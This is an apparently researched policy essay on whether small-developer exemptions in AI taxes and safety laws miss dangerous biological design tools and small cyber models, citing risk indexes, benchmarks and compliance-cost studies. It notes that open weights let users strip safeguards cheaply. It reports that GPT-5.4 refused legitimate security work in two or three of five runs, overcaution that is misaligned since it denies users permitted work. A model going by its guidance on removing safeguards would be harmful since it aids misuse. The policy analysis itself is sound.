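# Small-developer exemptions in AI risk taxes and rules, and the dangerous models they can miss

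## What a small-developer exemption is and why some small AI models strain it

A small-developer exemption is a provision in an AI tax or AI safety law that frees developers below a stated size from the tax, or from some of the law's duties. These developers are university labs, nonprofits and young companies. Lawyers call this kind of rule a de minimis exemption, after a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. It leaves out activity below a stated size because lawmakers think covering it would not be worth the cost. For example, customs offices have long let small parcels through without duty, and many countries excuse the smallest shops from registering for sales tax.

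A tax shows most clearly what an exemption can save. Suppose a return takes $4,000 of an accountant's time and costs the revenue office another $1,000 to process. If the developer owes $100, the country spends $5,000 to transfer $100 from the developer to the government. If the developer owes $10 million, the same $5,000 hardly matters. Economists use the term fixed compliance cost for the part of the cost of obeying a rule that does not shrink with the developer's size. It weighs most on small developers, which have less revenue to spread it over. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, observe that large firms can hire compliance teams for AI rules, while small ones must pay consultants or build the expertise from nothing. They think taxes burden small firms less than such rules do, since every firm already files taxes. That is fair for a tax on revenue, which a firm's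 accounts already record, but a tax on computation would need records that most small labs do not keep.

The case for an exemption assumes that little is at stake below the threshold. For a tax meant to raise money, this is almost always true, because a small taxpayer owes little. But a corrective tax, such as a carbon tax, is meant to make producers bear the expected harm they impose on others. Exempting small producers from a corrective tax or a safety rule loses little only if those producers do little harm. Developers of a few kinds of AI model may not meet that condition.

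### Small models that could do large harm

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological material. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, is a well-known example. Such tools already help with vaccines and cancer therapy, according to Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The worry is that some could also help a malicious person design a pathogen more transmissible or deadly than any now known.

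According to Halstead, most of the tools present limited risks, and thousands of people can already make viruses from scratch without AI. When Halstead wrote, nobody had published an assessment of how much risk the tools add. Novices were unlikely to use them successfully because the work takes both scientific and programming knowledge, though Halstead expected general-purpose AI systems to lower that barrier eventually. That barrier is probably lower now. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, record that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

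These tools are awkward for an exemption because of who builds them. Halstead writes that the leading ones are relatively cheap to develop and come from many research groups in many countries. The vast majority are also open source, so anyone can download, modify and run them. Open weights, meaning the publication of a model's learned parameters, matter most because they usually let a user remove safeguards easily and cheaply. The alternative is managed access, under which a developer lets only checked users run a model, with stricter checks for riskier models. A lab of six people may not have anyone to spare for those checks.

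The other troublesome category is the narrow cyber model, built or adapted mainly to find or exploit weaknesses in software. Defenders use such models to repair flaws, and attackers use them to break in. Faivre and Cen count AI-assisted cyberattacks among the costs that AI developers leave to others, since the victims bear the direct losses and legal bills and later pay for insurance and for hardening their systems. Bengio and colleagues report more evidence of malicious actors and state-associated groups using AI in real operations. Both works, however, are mainly about general-purpose models from large companies. The case that a *small* developer's cyber model could do very large harm has less support than the biological case. It depends mostly on a small team taking an open-weight model that someone else trained at great expense and specialising it for comparatively little money. Faivre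 and Cen raise, but do not settle, the question of whether a firm that does this counts as a developer.

### Computation as a measure of size, and as something to tax

Training computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, which measures hardware speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes the two. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOPS for a million seconds, a little under twelve days, performs 10^21 FLOP. A million such chips running for the same time perform 10^27 FLOP, a 1 followed by 27 zeros.

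According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the amount of computation used to train a general-purpose model correlates with its capabilities, and hence its risks, and also indicates whether its developer has the resources to handle regulation. If both links hold, exempting small training runs does little harm, because the developers of dangerous models can afford to comply. The paper acknowledges that the link to risk is perhaps the most controversial part of its case. Halstead expects training computation to predict danger even less reliably for biological tools because they differ so much from one another, and almost all those publicly known at the time had used less than 10^23 FLOP.

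A compute tax, or "FLOP tax", charges developers per unit of computation used to train a model. As of December 2026, no government appears to levy one. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a post for the Tax Policy Center, treat it as one of the leading proposals, and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *Will businesses be taxed for using AI*, places it among ideas from policy research. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists American local, state and federal options, including taxes on data centres, cloud computing and chips, but has no separate entry for training computation. That list covers only the United States, but Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) found in May that governments elsewhere had also yet to work out exactly what they would tax.

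Virginia has come closest. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators pay 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour their data centres consume between July 2026 and July 2028. Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, calls it the first statewide American tax of its kind. The rate is the same whether the electricity trains a model or stores photographs, so the tax falls on AI only incidentally. It seems to contain a de minimis exemption, since the statutory definition of a data centre refers to equipment handling at least one megawatt of power. A facility drawing a steady megawatt would owe about $96,000 a year. On this reading, a university's machine room well below that size would owe nothing.

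Other proposals would tax the use of AI instead of its training. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an American bill for an excise tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and produces. Faivre and Cen point out that a token tax would not cover model training. It would also miss a biological tool that a researcher downloads for free and runs on a local machine, because nothing is sold.

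### Three ways to spare the small

Lawmakers can write an exemption as a cliff, an allowance or a taper, and the choice matters a lot to anyone near the threshold. For example, a tax of $1 per unit might be meant to exempt producers of up to 100 units.

Under a cliff, a producer that exceeds the threshold by even one unit owes the whole tax. An allowance leaves a first amount untaxed for every producer, however large. A taper starts with the same tax-free amount but gradually reduces it as the producer grows. In this example, it shrinks by half a unit for every unit above 100 and reaches zero at 300.

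| Units produced | Tax with a cliff | Tax with an allowance | Tax with a taper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 101 | $101 | $1 | $1.50 |
| 200 | $200 | $100 | $150 |
| 300 | $300 | $200 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $900 | $1,000 |

With the cliff, the 101st unit costs its producer $101, which gives the producer a strong reason not to make it. Economists look for this effect in data as bunching, an excess of firms that stay just below a threshold to remain exempt. Faivre and Cen expect something similar in AI, where a cutoff on training computation or model size would encourage firms to restructure around it. The allowance removes the jump but saves even the largest producer $100. The taper takes that saving back from large producers, but while it does so each extra unit costs $1.50 instead of $1, so growth is somewhat more expensive for mid-sized firms.

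Safety duties are harder to divide than taxes. A developer can pay a small fraction of a tax, but a third of a security audit may be of little use, so exemptions from rules tend towards a cliff, where developers have no duties below a threshold and full duties above it. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by giving smaller developers less demanding duties. They can also add a hazard test, which removes the exemption when a model's assessed capacity for harm passes a stated level.

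### What a compute tax would collect from a small lab

A compute tax that collected $100 million on a training run of 10^27 FLOP would charge 10^-19 dollars per FLOP. At that rate, the tax would be $100,000 on a run of 10^24 FLOP, $100 on a run of 10^21, and one cent on a run of 10^17.

Exempting the small runs therefore costs the treasury almost nothing. A million runs of 10^21 FLOP would together pay $100 million, the same as the one large run. If each return cost $5,000 to prepare and process, as in the earlier example, collecting that $100 million from the small runs would cost $5 billion. Even if every developer, including the largest, had a tax-free allowance of 10^24 FLOP, the large run's $100 million bill would fall by only $100,000.

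Taxing the small runs at this rate would also deter almost nothing. A lab that has put a year of two researchers' time into a model will not drop it over $100. At 10^21 FLOP, computing is likely to be a minor part of the project's cost, next to salaries and laboratory work. The tax would therefore matter little to the lab even though, if both developers pay the same price for computation, $100 is as big a share of its computing bill as $100 million is of the large developer's. Gordon and Patel describe a conflict within any AI tax: one that sharply reduces the taxed activity shrinks its own base, while one that raises serious money can probably do little to slow AI down. A compute tax on a run of 10^21 FLOP would neither reduce the activity sharply nor raise serious money.

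A charge based on danger could be much larger than a compute tax, even for a small model. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht restates the textbook principle that the best corrective tax equals the marginal external damage, the harm that a little more of the activity does to other people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lab with a yearly budget of $2 million trains a biological design tool with 10^21 FLOP, and that publishing it adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million, which is five times the lab's yearly budget and 100,000 times its compute tax. Raising the rate per FLOP until this lab paid $10 million would leave the developer of the 10^27 FLOP run owing $10 trillion, so no single rate could suit both developers.

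For the lab, a $10 million charge amounts to a ban. If the estimate is right and the model is worth less than $10 million to the world, a corrective tax should stop it. But if the added chance is one in ten million, the charge drops to $100,000, and there is very little data to show which estimate is right. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of AI catastrophes "inherently speculative". Albrecht argues that computation may also have good side effects, since other people learn from the training of models, and that the right "tax" for these is a subsidy. This argument is about AI in general, but it seems stronger for openly published biology, where a lab earns nothing from the vaccine research that others build on its work. It is quite possible that the correct charge is below zero for most biological tools and ruinously high for a few.

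Taxing profits does not solve this problem. Faivre and Cen suggest that taxes on unusually high profits may suit the catastrophic and biological risks of large models, because such taxes fall on the firms that gain most from building those models. A university lab has no such profits, so it would owe nothing, whatever its model could do.

### The case for sparing small developers and the case for reaching them

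Supporters of an exemption for small developers can cite Halstead's judgement that most biological tools present limited risks. A rule that covered every tool would apply mostly to low-risk ones and would slow useful medicine. Compliance could also be harder than the chatbot industry's experience suggests. Companies test chatbots largely by trying to draw out dangerous information that experts already have. Halstead warns that testing a biological tool in the same way might mean producing dangerous information that nobody had before, and that checking whether it was right could require making the virus. Few people would want a university department to do that just to comply with a rule. Because the developers are scattered over many countries, a heavy rule in one country may also move the work to another.

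However, a pathogen design is just as dangerous when it comes from a lab with a small budget. Halstead expects the number of groups able to build these tools to grow rapidly as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, and doubts that such a large and varied set of groups would all follow voluntary norms. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and Faivre and Cen argue that where harm is hard to reverse, a tax should apply close to the point of production, before release. A small-developer exemption prevents this early tax on the models that labs are most likely to give away.

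Much of the disagreement is about whether a regulator can identify the few dangerous models without imposing the full expense on all the others. Halstead proposes that governments begin by reviewing the published literature for signs of dangerous capabilities, so that the state does the work and avoids risky experiments. If that is good enough to support a hazard test, most small labs could keep their exemption. Otherwise, lawmakers have to choose between burdening many harmless projects and missing some dangerous ones. They can make that choice separately for taxes and safety duties, though. A legislature can waive a $100 compute tax and still require the lab to tell a regulator what it is about to publish.

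## Finding out who the small developers are and how dangerous their models are

Nobody seems to have published a list of developers that gives the size of each and rates how dangerous its models are, though a legislature drafting an exemption would want one. For biology, one organisation has catalogued models and their makers without rating the danger, and two others have rated a few dozen tools without naming the tools. For cyber, there are only scattered papers, mostly by teams reporting on their own models.

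### Who makes biological models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, built the catalogue with money from Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. It lists 1,196 models released after September 2024, with citation counts as of February 2026. Epoch AI searched three academic indexes and got roughly 34,000 results. It used a language model to discard papers that did not describe training a relevant model, first by title and abstract, then by full text. Another language model extracted each AI model's name, size, training data, openness and safeguards. Staff checked every field by hand only for 72 models that they considered notable, for example because the paper had over 100 citations or appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. They also checked every entry that listed a safeguard.

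Universities made the vast majority of the models, followed by research institutes and then companies. The pattern reverses among the 72 notable models, where companies are far more prominent. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the most influential models tend to come from industry. If so, an exemption could spare many academic groups and still leave most of the influential models covered by the law.

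The reversal is weak evidence, though. The database also includes frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose systems, such as GPT-5.2, which come from large companies. The published percentages for safeguards imply about 22 of them. If all 22 count as notable, which seems likely, they make up nearly a third of the notable models, so the reversal among models made specifically for biology must be weaker than it looks. Citations also measure how well known a model is, and a little-known model can still be dangerous.

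The database also doesn't show which developers are small, because it lists institutions but not their budgets, staff or revenue. For academic models, size also depends on whom the law counts as the developer. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took four months to build Boltz-1, an open-source model that matches the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. Three students are a very small developer, but their university is a very large organisation. Nearly every academic model in the database has a small developer if the law counts the lab, but perhaps very few do if it counts the university.

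Epoch AI had estimates of training computation for only a small subset of the models, and these ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would finish the smallest run in under two minutes and the largest in about 32 years. A thousand such chips would finish the largest in about twelve days. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs millions of dollars, but the largest runs in biology still use only about a hundredth of the computation used to train frontier language models.

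The cost of computing may not hold small labs back. Epoch AI thinks the availability and quality of data limit biological models more than computation does, and that computation might matter even less for misuse. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost around $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The Protein Data Bank, the collection of protein structures used to train AlphaFold 2, took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to build. A small lab that trains on public data of this kind pays almost none of that.

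About a fifth of the models in the database (253) are fine-tuned, meaning that their makers took an existing model and trained it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The most common starting point is ESM-2, a protein language model, which 58 of them build on. Fine-tuning could take very little computation even when the result draws on a much larger training run by somebody else. Faivre and Cen's question of who counts as the developer therefore applies to these models.

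### Open models with few safeguards

About 58% of the models come with public code for running them, and 46% with public training data. Only 3.8% are available solely through an online interface that the developer controls. Just 23% have open weights, which seems low given Halstead's remark that the vast majority of leading tools are open source. Part of the difference may be that Epoch AI told its language model to record open weights only where a paper explicitly mentioned them, so it probably missed some that labs posted elsewhere. Withholding the weights of a model that is cheap to train also protects less than withholding those of a chatbot, because anyone with the training code, the data and a modest budget can train a copy.

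Only 2.5% of the developers' papers document a risk assessment before release, and 2.3% report testing whether the model could do something dangerous. Only 3.2% of models have any safeguards, and more than half of those are frontier language models, 95% of which have them. Among the remaining models, which are biological, the share is 1.4%, or roughly 17 of nearly 1,200. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) cites a separate survey with much the same result, which found safeguards on 3% of 375 biological tools.

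Most of these labs may have skipped a risk assessment because their model plainly did not need one. A model that predicts how well a drug candidate dissolves, for example, is unlikely to raise concern. But a regulator that based a hazard test on developers' published assessments would have none for about 97% of the models.

The database lists organisations for only about 72% of the models, and it leaves out papers that the researchers would have had to buy individually. Language models filled in 1,124 of the entries without a full human check. The database also misses most of what companies build for themselves. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative based on expert interviews, Teran (2026) names Isomorphic Labs and Nabla as companies that give outsiders no access to their latest models. Because companies often don't publish their work, universities are probably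 somewhat less dominant than they appear.

### Thirteen red tools without names

RAND, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to rate the danger of AI-enabled biological tools directly in their Global Risk Index, published in September 2025. Zakaria (2026) describes the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The team collected 1,131 tools: 890 from a literature search, 196 from experts and 45 from a targeted search. It narrowed these to 367 that might have capabilities at the frontier of the field, then to 57 chosen to cover a range of tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse. It rated each of these on what it could contribute to misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the two ratings into a single score.

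RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools red, meaning that the team recommended action, and 15 amber, meaning that they needed a case-by-case look. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to RAND, several of the red tools can help predict which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. Availability counts towards the score, so an open tool is more likely to be rated red, and the figure doesn't show that dangerous tools are especially likely to be open. Chan and colleagues also report no correlation in the index between a tool's capabilities for misuse and its accessibility. This is less alarming than a tendency to publish the worst tools, but it suggests that developers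 were not holding back the more dangerous ones.

Zakaria presents the ratings as a way to choose which tools to examine in more depth, and lists proper testing of the priority tools among the next steps. A red rating falls well short of proof that a tool can help anyone do harm. The rating exercise is similar to the literature review that Halstead had proposed as a safe first step for governments.

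The count of 13 red tools is also incomplete, because the team left 310 shortlisted tools unrated. If those were red as often as the 57 rated tools, there would be about 70 more, but the team did not pick the 57 at random, so the true number could be quite different. This is fairly encouraging for an exemption, because a regulator might be able to examine 80 or so tools closely. It could hardly do the same for every model in the field, since Epoch AI found new ones appearing at roughly 70 a month.

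The public cannot find out who made the red tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend research competition, point out that the index names none of the 57 tools. They think the omission was deliberate, because a list of the most worrying tools would also help people who want to misuse them. They report that protein engineering had more tools needing immediate action than any other category, but without the names, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 13 red tools came from small labs, or how many a given size limit would exempt.

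The 57 tools came from 24 countries, and open publication is more typical of academic groups than of drug companies. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, lead author on a later RAND study, says that pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies already restrict access to much of what they build, and is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from academia. Several of the red tools probably came from universities or nonprofits, but that is a guess. A government may be able to learn more from the observatory RAND is building to keep the ratings up to date, with detailed assessments for trusted governments and a self-assessment calculator for developers.

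### Narrow cyber models from small teams

How much a small team can achieve by fine-tuning an open-weight model depends heavily on the task, and the evidence on this has improved considerably since 2025.

Small models do well at recognising flaws in code. In *VulnLLM-R* (2025), Nie, Li and colleagues from four American universities describe training a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. It outperformed larger commercial models of the time at spotting vulnerable code. With extra software around it, it also found 15 previously unknown flaws in five popular projects. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes a family of models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The largest beat several general models, including GPT-4o and o1, at matching reported bugs to their underlying weaknesses. GPT-4o and o1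 were already old in October 2025, so the comparison somewhat favours the small models.

In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) used newer general models for comparison. Their company, SuperIntel, built two models from an open 80-billion-parameter model, one for defence and one for attack. In a test on 150 code samples, the defence model wrongly flagged 9.7% of the safe ones, while six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrongly flagged between 15% and 46%.

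The result for attack is harder to interpret. The general models found only 4–8% of 118 known flaws in five web applications that the company had built for the test, and 10–19% when they could use standard security tools. Agents that followed a professional testing procedure detected more than half of the flaws within each family. However, the procedure also worked with Claude or Gemini in place of SuperIntel's attack model, so the procedure may account for most of the gain. The attack model's clear advantage is that it never refuses, whereas GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three of every five runs. A criminal might well prefer such a model even if it were weaker.

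Two other tests come closer to what an attacker does. Cybench has 40 challenges from hacking competitions. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw in real software. The scores for small models below come from *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), *CyberGym* (2025), which introduced the test of that name, and *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026). The scores for Claude models are Anthropic's own, as reported in two web summaries titled *Cybench* and *CyberGym*.

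| Model | Parameters | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before cyber training | 32 billion | 5% | – |
| CTF-Dojo-32B, the same model after it | 32 billion | 17.5% | – |
| Three models specialised for coding (2025) | 32 billion each | – | 2% or less |
| Best of three Feyospace models (September 2026) | 27 to 122 billion across the three | – | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not public | 96% | 65% |
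| Claude Opus 4.6 | not public | 100% | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | not public | 100% | 83% |

The Cybench scores are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges and the teams used different software around their models. But the gap is too wide for these differences to explain. In 2025 a small specialised model was far behind what the large companies would have within months. The three coding models also show that training on one narrow skill did not carry over to another.

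A year later, Li and colleagues, an independent team of seven, scored 63.24% on CyberGym and ranked tenth on its public leaderboard on 1 September 2026. That score is close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's and about 20 points below Mythos Preview's. Newer general models have come out since April, so the gap to the best models is probably larger. Still, a team of seven is a small developer under almost any definition, and this result is the best evidence so far that such a team can build a strong cyber model.

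Much of that strength probably came from the models the team started with. The team's own training improved the three models by an average of 23.76%. An OpenAI paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), found that extra cyber training did little for the company's open-weight model. Most of the remaining failures came from a lack of general skill at long tasks. This suggests that small developers' cyber models will improve mainly as large companies release better open weights.

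Open models are catching up with closed ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, scored 32% on a test of building complete exploits, up from 24% for the best earlier open model. It was still well behind closed models. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how well AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, cites an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that open models lag the best closed ones by four months.

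How much danger a small developer's model adds depends on what an attacker could otherwise use. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to vetted partners, as Teran recounts, so most attackers had no legitimate way to use it. For them, the relevant comparison is the best model they can download or run without being refused. A small team's model could therefore add real danger even if it trailed the most advanced models by many months, but it would add very little if it only matched an open model that everyone already had.

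### What small models can do on cheap hardware

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a RAND position paper, examines the broader concern that small models, which it defines as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, are gaining dangerous abilities. Puri downloaded test results for over 5,000 open language models from a public leaderboard and found that the model size needed for a given average score had fallen. For example, the size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

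Puri then estimated how much computation it would take to run digital attacks, including disinformation campaigns, fraudulent emails, cloned voices and fake images. Each estimate started from a real case, such as the automated posting around the Brexit referendum. Puri broke the case into pieces of text, sound and images, measured what it took to generate each one on a graphics chip, and varied the assumptions in repeated simulations. Consumer-grade hardware was enough for nearly all the campaigns. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computation than even the upper estimates required.

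The comparison with legitimate work is probably the most useful part for anyone designing an exemption. Puri measured five ordinary workloads, including protein structure prediction, and every one needed more computation than any of the attacks. The computation for one typical academic experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. A computation limit low enough to catch the attacks would also catch all five ordinary workloads.

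The study has limits, several of which Puri acknowledges. It assumes that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out the campaigns, which nobody has fully shown. Developers may also have tuned their models to do well on the leaderboard's tests, which would exaggerate how fast small models are improving. The study covers only digital harms, mostly fraud and deception. Puri says that designing a deadly pathogen might take very little computation, but did not measure this.

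A further difficulty for an exemption is that a small model need not have a small developer. Meta's Llama models feature prominently in the study, and Meta would not qualify for relief under any sensible size limit. Puri also mostly measures the computation needed to use a trained model. The study is good evidence that computation is a poor guide to some kinds of harm, but much weaker evidence about university labs and startups.

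### How much danger small developers add

Sceptics make the good point that a design on a screen harms nobody until someone makes it, which takes skill and equipment. In their review, Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks, though it helped them get slightly further. The effect was much larger for work at a computer. In a 2026 study, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate on biosecurity-related tasks as novices with only the internet. According to the review, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in an experiment. The closest result was a set of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria.

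These studies are more reassuring about chatbots than about biological design tools. They mostly tested novices, while the main worry about design tools has been that they could help experts. A trained group with its own laboratory has already passed the barrier that stopped the 153 participants. There is disagreement even about novices, since Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis according to which the importance of hands-on skill is overstated.

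The tools may also be less capable than their descriptions suggest. Teran reports that large biological models still do badly on cases unlike their training data, especially when predicting how mutations affect viruses. That is a problem for the index, because RAND lists predicting immune escape among the functions of its red tools. But Teran adds that purpose-built tools still beat large models on specific tasks. If so, the dangerous predictions that do work may come from narrow tools, which a small lab can afford to build. Guerra's own summary, in Axios, was that most of the dangerous thresholds in biology had not yet been crossed.

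It is also unclear whether small developers will matter for much longer. Chan and colleagues note that Claude, a general model, has designed new proteins that bind to chosen targets, and that experiments confirmed the designs. In April 2026 OpenAI released a model specifically for biology to approved users. Teran thinks that private datasets could concentrate the most advanced abilities in well-funded companies. If so, an exemption for small developers would miss less of the danger over time. This has not happened yet, at least not everywhere. In December 2025, for example, the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a protein design tool about ten times faster than its predecessor, as open-source software.

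General models may also make the small tools more dangerous instead of replacing them. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects people to ask AI agents their biology questions, and the agents to use a set of narrow tools and explain the results in plain language. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, likewise focuses on agents' use of design tools in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) and sets aside many defensive and analytic tools. Righetti and colleagues also warn that agents could help people build new biological models for narrow, harmful purposes, although a shortage of suitable data may prevent this.

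If agents do work this way, a tool can become more dangerous after its release without its developer changing anything. A lab might publish a model that only a few hundred specialists can operate, and a year later another company's general agent might operate it for anyone who asks. A hazard test done only at release would miss this increase in danger.

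## Weighing the cost of compliance against the harm left uncovered

An exemption is worth having if the compliance costs it saves exceed the harm it allows. The costs are easier to study, and the evidence on them comes mostly from older fields such as pollution and employment law.

### How compliance costs change with size

In the 2004 law article *Does Size Matter?*, Bradford splits the cost of complying with a rule into a fixed part and a part that grows with the firm. The fixed part includes reading the rule, working out whether it applies, designing forms and training staff. A firm that rewrites its job description for an administrative assistant to satisfy discrimination law pays the same whether it hires ten assistants a year or one every ten years. Even the part that grows can cost less per unit in a large firm, because a full-time specialist files reports faster than a generalist.

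Bradford reviewed many cost studies and found flaws in every kind. Agencies forecast the cost of their own rules before adopting them, so they have a motive to guess low, and some assume that costs are proportional to firm size. Firms surveyed about their spending have a motive to guess high. Other researchers compare an industry before and after a rule, but they struggle to separate the rule's effect from other changes. Most of the studies still found that small firms pay more relative to their size. For example, Crain and Hopkins estimated for the US Small Business Administration that firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal rules in 2000, 60% more than larger firms.

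Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013), in *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?*, found the opposite for pollution. They matched Census Bureau surveys of what American factories spent on running their pollution controls with data on each factory's output, which gave them 321,526 yearly records from between 1974 and 2005. Within the same industry, state and year, factories with at least 1,000 employees spent between $1.92 and $5.49 more per $1,000 of output than factories with fewer than 50. The range is wide because about half of the smallest factories reported spending nothing, compared with 5% of the largest. The lower figure treats those zeros as genuine, and the higher one treats them as unrecorded spending.

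Becker and colleagues also cite Harrington's harsh criticism of the Small Business Administration's studies. Harrington says Crain and Hopkins measured firm size by number of employees and ignored sales, which pointed to the opposite conclusion. This criticism weakens the environmental part of the estimate that Bradford quotes, but not the rest of Bradford's evidence.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Becker and colleagues measured what small factories paid under rules that gave them lighter duties and fewer inspections, and they think this leniency outweighed any fixed costs. Bradford had warned that comparing large and small firms means little when the small ones are partly exempt. A legislature needs to know what small developers would pay if the law covered them fully, and the factory data cannot show that. The data also reveal little about firms that never opened.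 Becker and colleagues cite earlier work in which industries with high pollution costs had fewer small start-ups, and they warn that fixed costs may keep new small plants out.

The fixed part of the compliance cost is probably larger for AI than for pollution. A factory that doubles its output has more waste to treat every year. But assessing a biological design tool before release takes roughly the same work whether its developer has six employees or six thousand, because the work depends on the tool. Small labs could reduce the cost by sharing a testing service. Bradford describes a similar arrangement, in which American pension providers sold small firms a standard plan for less than each firm would have paid to design its own.

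### The size at which a rule begins to pay

Bradford turns these costs into a formula for the size of an exemption. Suppose a rule costs a firm a fixed amount F, plus a for each unit of size, and prevents harm worth b for each unit of size. The rule costs more than it is worth when F + a × size is greater than b × size, so the law should exempt every firm smaller than

F ÷ (b − a).

If F is $50,000, a is $1 and b is $3, the exemption should stop at 25,000 units.

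Bradford then tries other assumptions. Richard Pierce, a law professor, argued that small businesses do more than their share of the harm that rules exist to prevent, while Ralph Nader and other populists blamed big business. In Bradford's model, some exemption makes sense on either view, because a small enough firm does almost no harm but still has to pay the fixed cost F. Giving smaller firms lighter duties does not remove the case for an exemption, since even the lightest duty has a fixed cost.

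Two practical problems make Bradford less confident. Legislators have to draft exemptions, firms have to find out whether they qualify, and regulators have to police the boundary. Some firms also limit their growth to stay exempt. *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold* (2024) finds that turnover growth in Britain slows by about one percentage point when firms are close to the level at which they must register for value-added tax. Both problems lower the best threshold for an exemption, possibly to zero.

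Bradford does not think an exemption is justified just because some firms cannot afford the rule and might close, though politicians often treat that as reason enough. The relevant cost is that of the firm's cheapest response, which may be to close or to merge. Bradford imagines five identical firms that would each pay 100 to comply with a rule worth 90 per firm, which seems to justify an exemption. But if the five could merge at a cost of 50, and the merged firm could comply for 350, the total cost would be 400 and the benefit 450, so the law should cover them.

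This reasoning needs care with university labs. Suppose a lab drops a model because it cannot afford to comply. If the model was worth $60,000 to the lab and nothing to anyone else, society loses $60,000. If the lab would have given the model away, and other researchers would have got $5 million of use out of it, society loses over $5 million. Dropping the model may still be the lab's cheapest option, because the lab has no reason to count most of that loss.

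### Why costlier compliance need not mean a larger exemption

In Bradford's formula, a higher fixed cost always means a larger exemption. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) shows that this may not hold when firms choose how much to produce.

Kaplow's model has many firms that sell the same product at a fixed price. Some are more productive than others, but the regulator can see only how much each one produces. Each unit causes harm to outsiders of hN if the firm is unregulated and a smaller but still positive amount, hR, if it is regulated. A regulated firm pays a fixed cost K plus a cost k on each unit. Firms that produce no more than a set quantity, E, are exempt and pay neither cost, while a firm that produces more than E pays K and also pays k on every unit, including the first E.

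Firms respond in three ways, depending on how productive they are. The most productive firms produce well above E and comply, but they produce a little less than they would without the rule because k works like a tax on each unit. The least productive firms would have stayed below E anyway, so the rule doesn't change their output. Those in between all produce exactly E.

Now suppose the regulator raises E slightly. A few regulated firms that were only just willing to comply cut their output to E and become exempt. If such a firm was producing Q units, the harm it does changes from hR × Q to hN × E. Each unit is more harmful than before, but there are fewer units. Meanwhile the firms already bunched at E each produce slightly more, which adds to their profits and also to the harm. If the best exemption leaves some firms in each group, these effects must cancel out:

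(hR × Q − hN × E) × (firms that drop down) + (extra profit − extra harm from the bunched firms) = 0.

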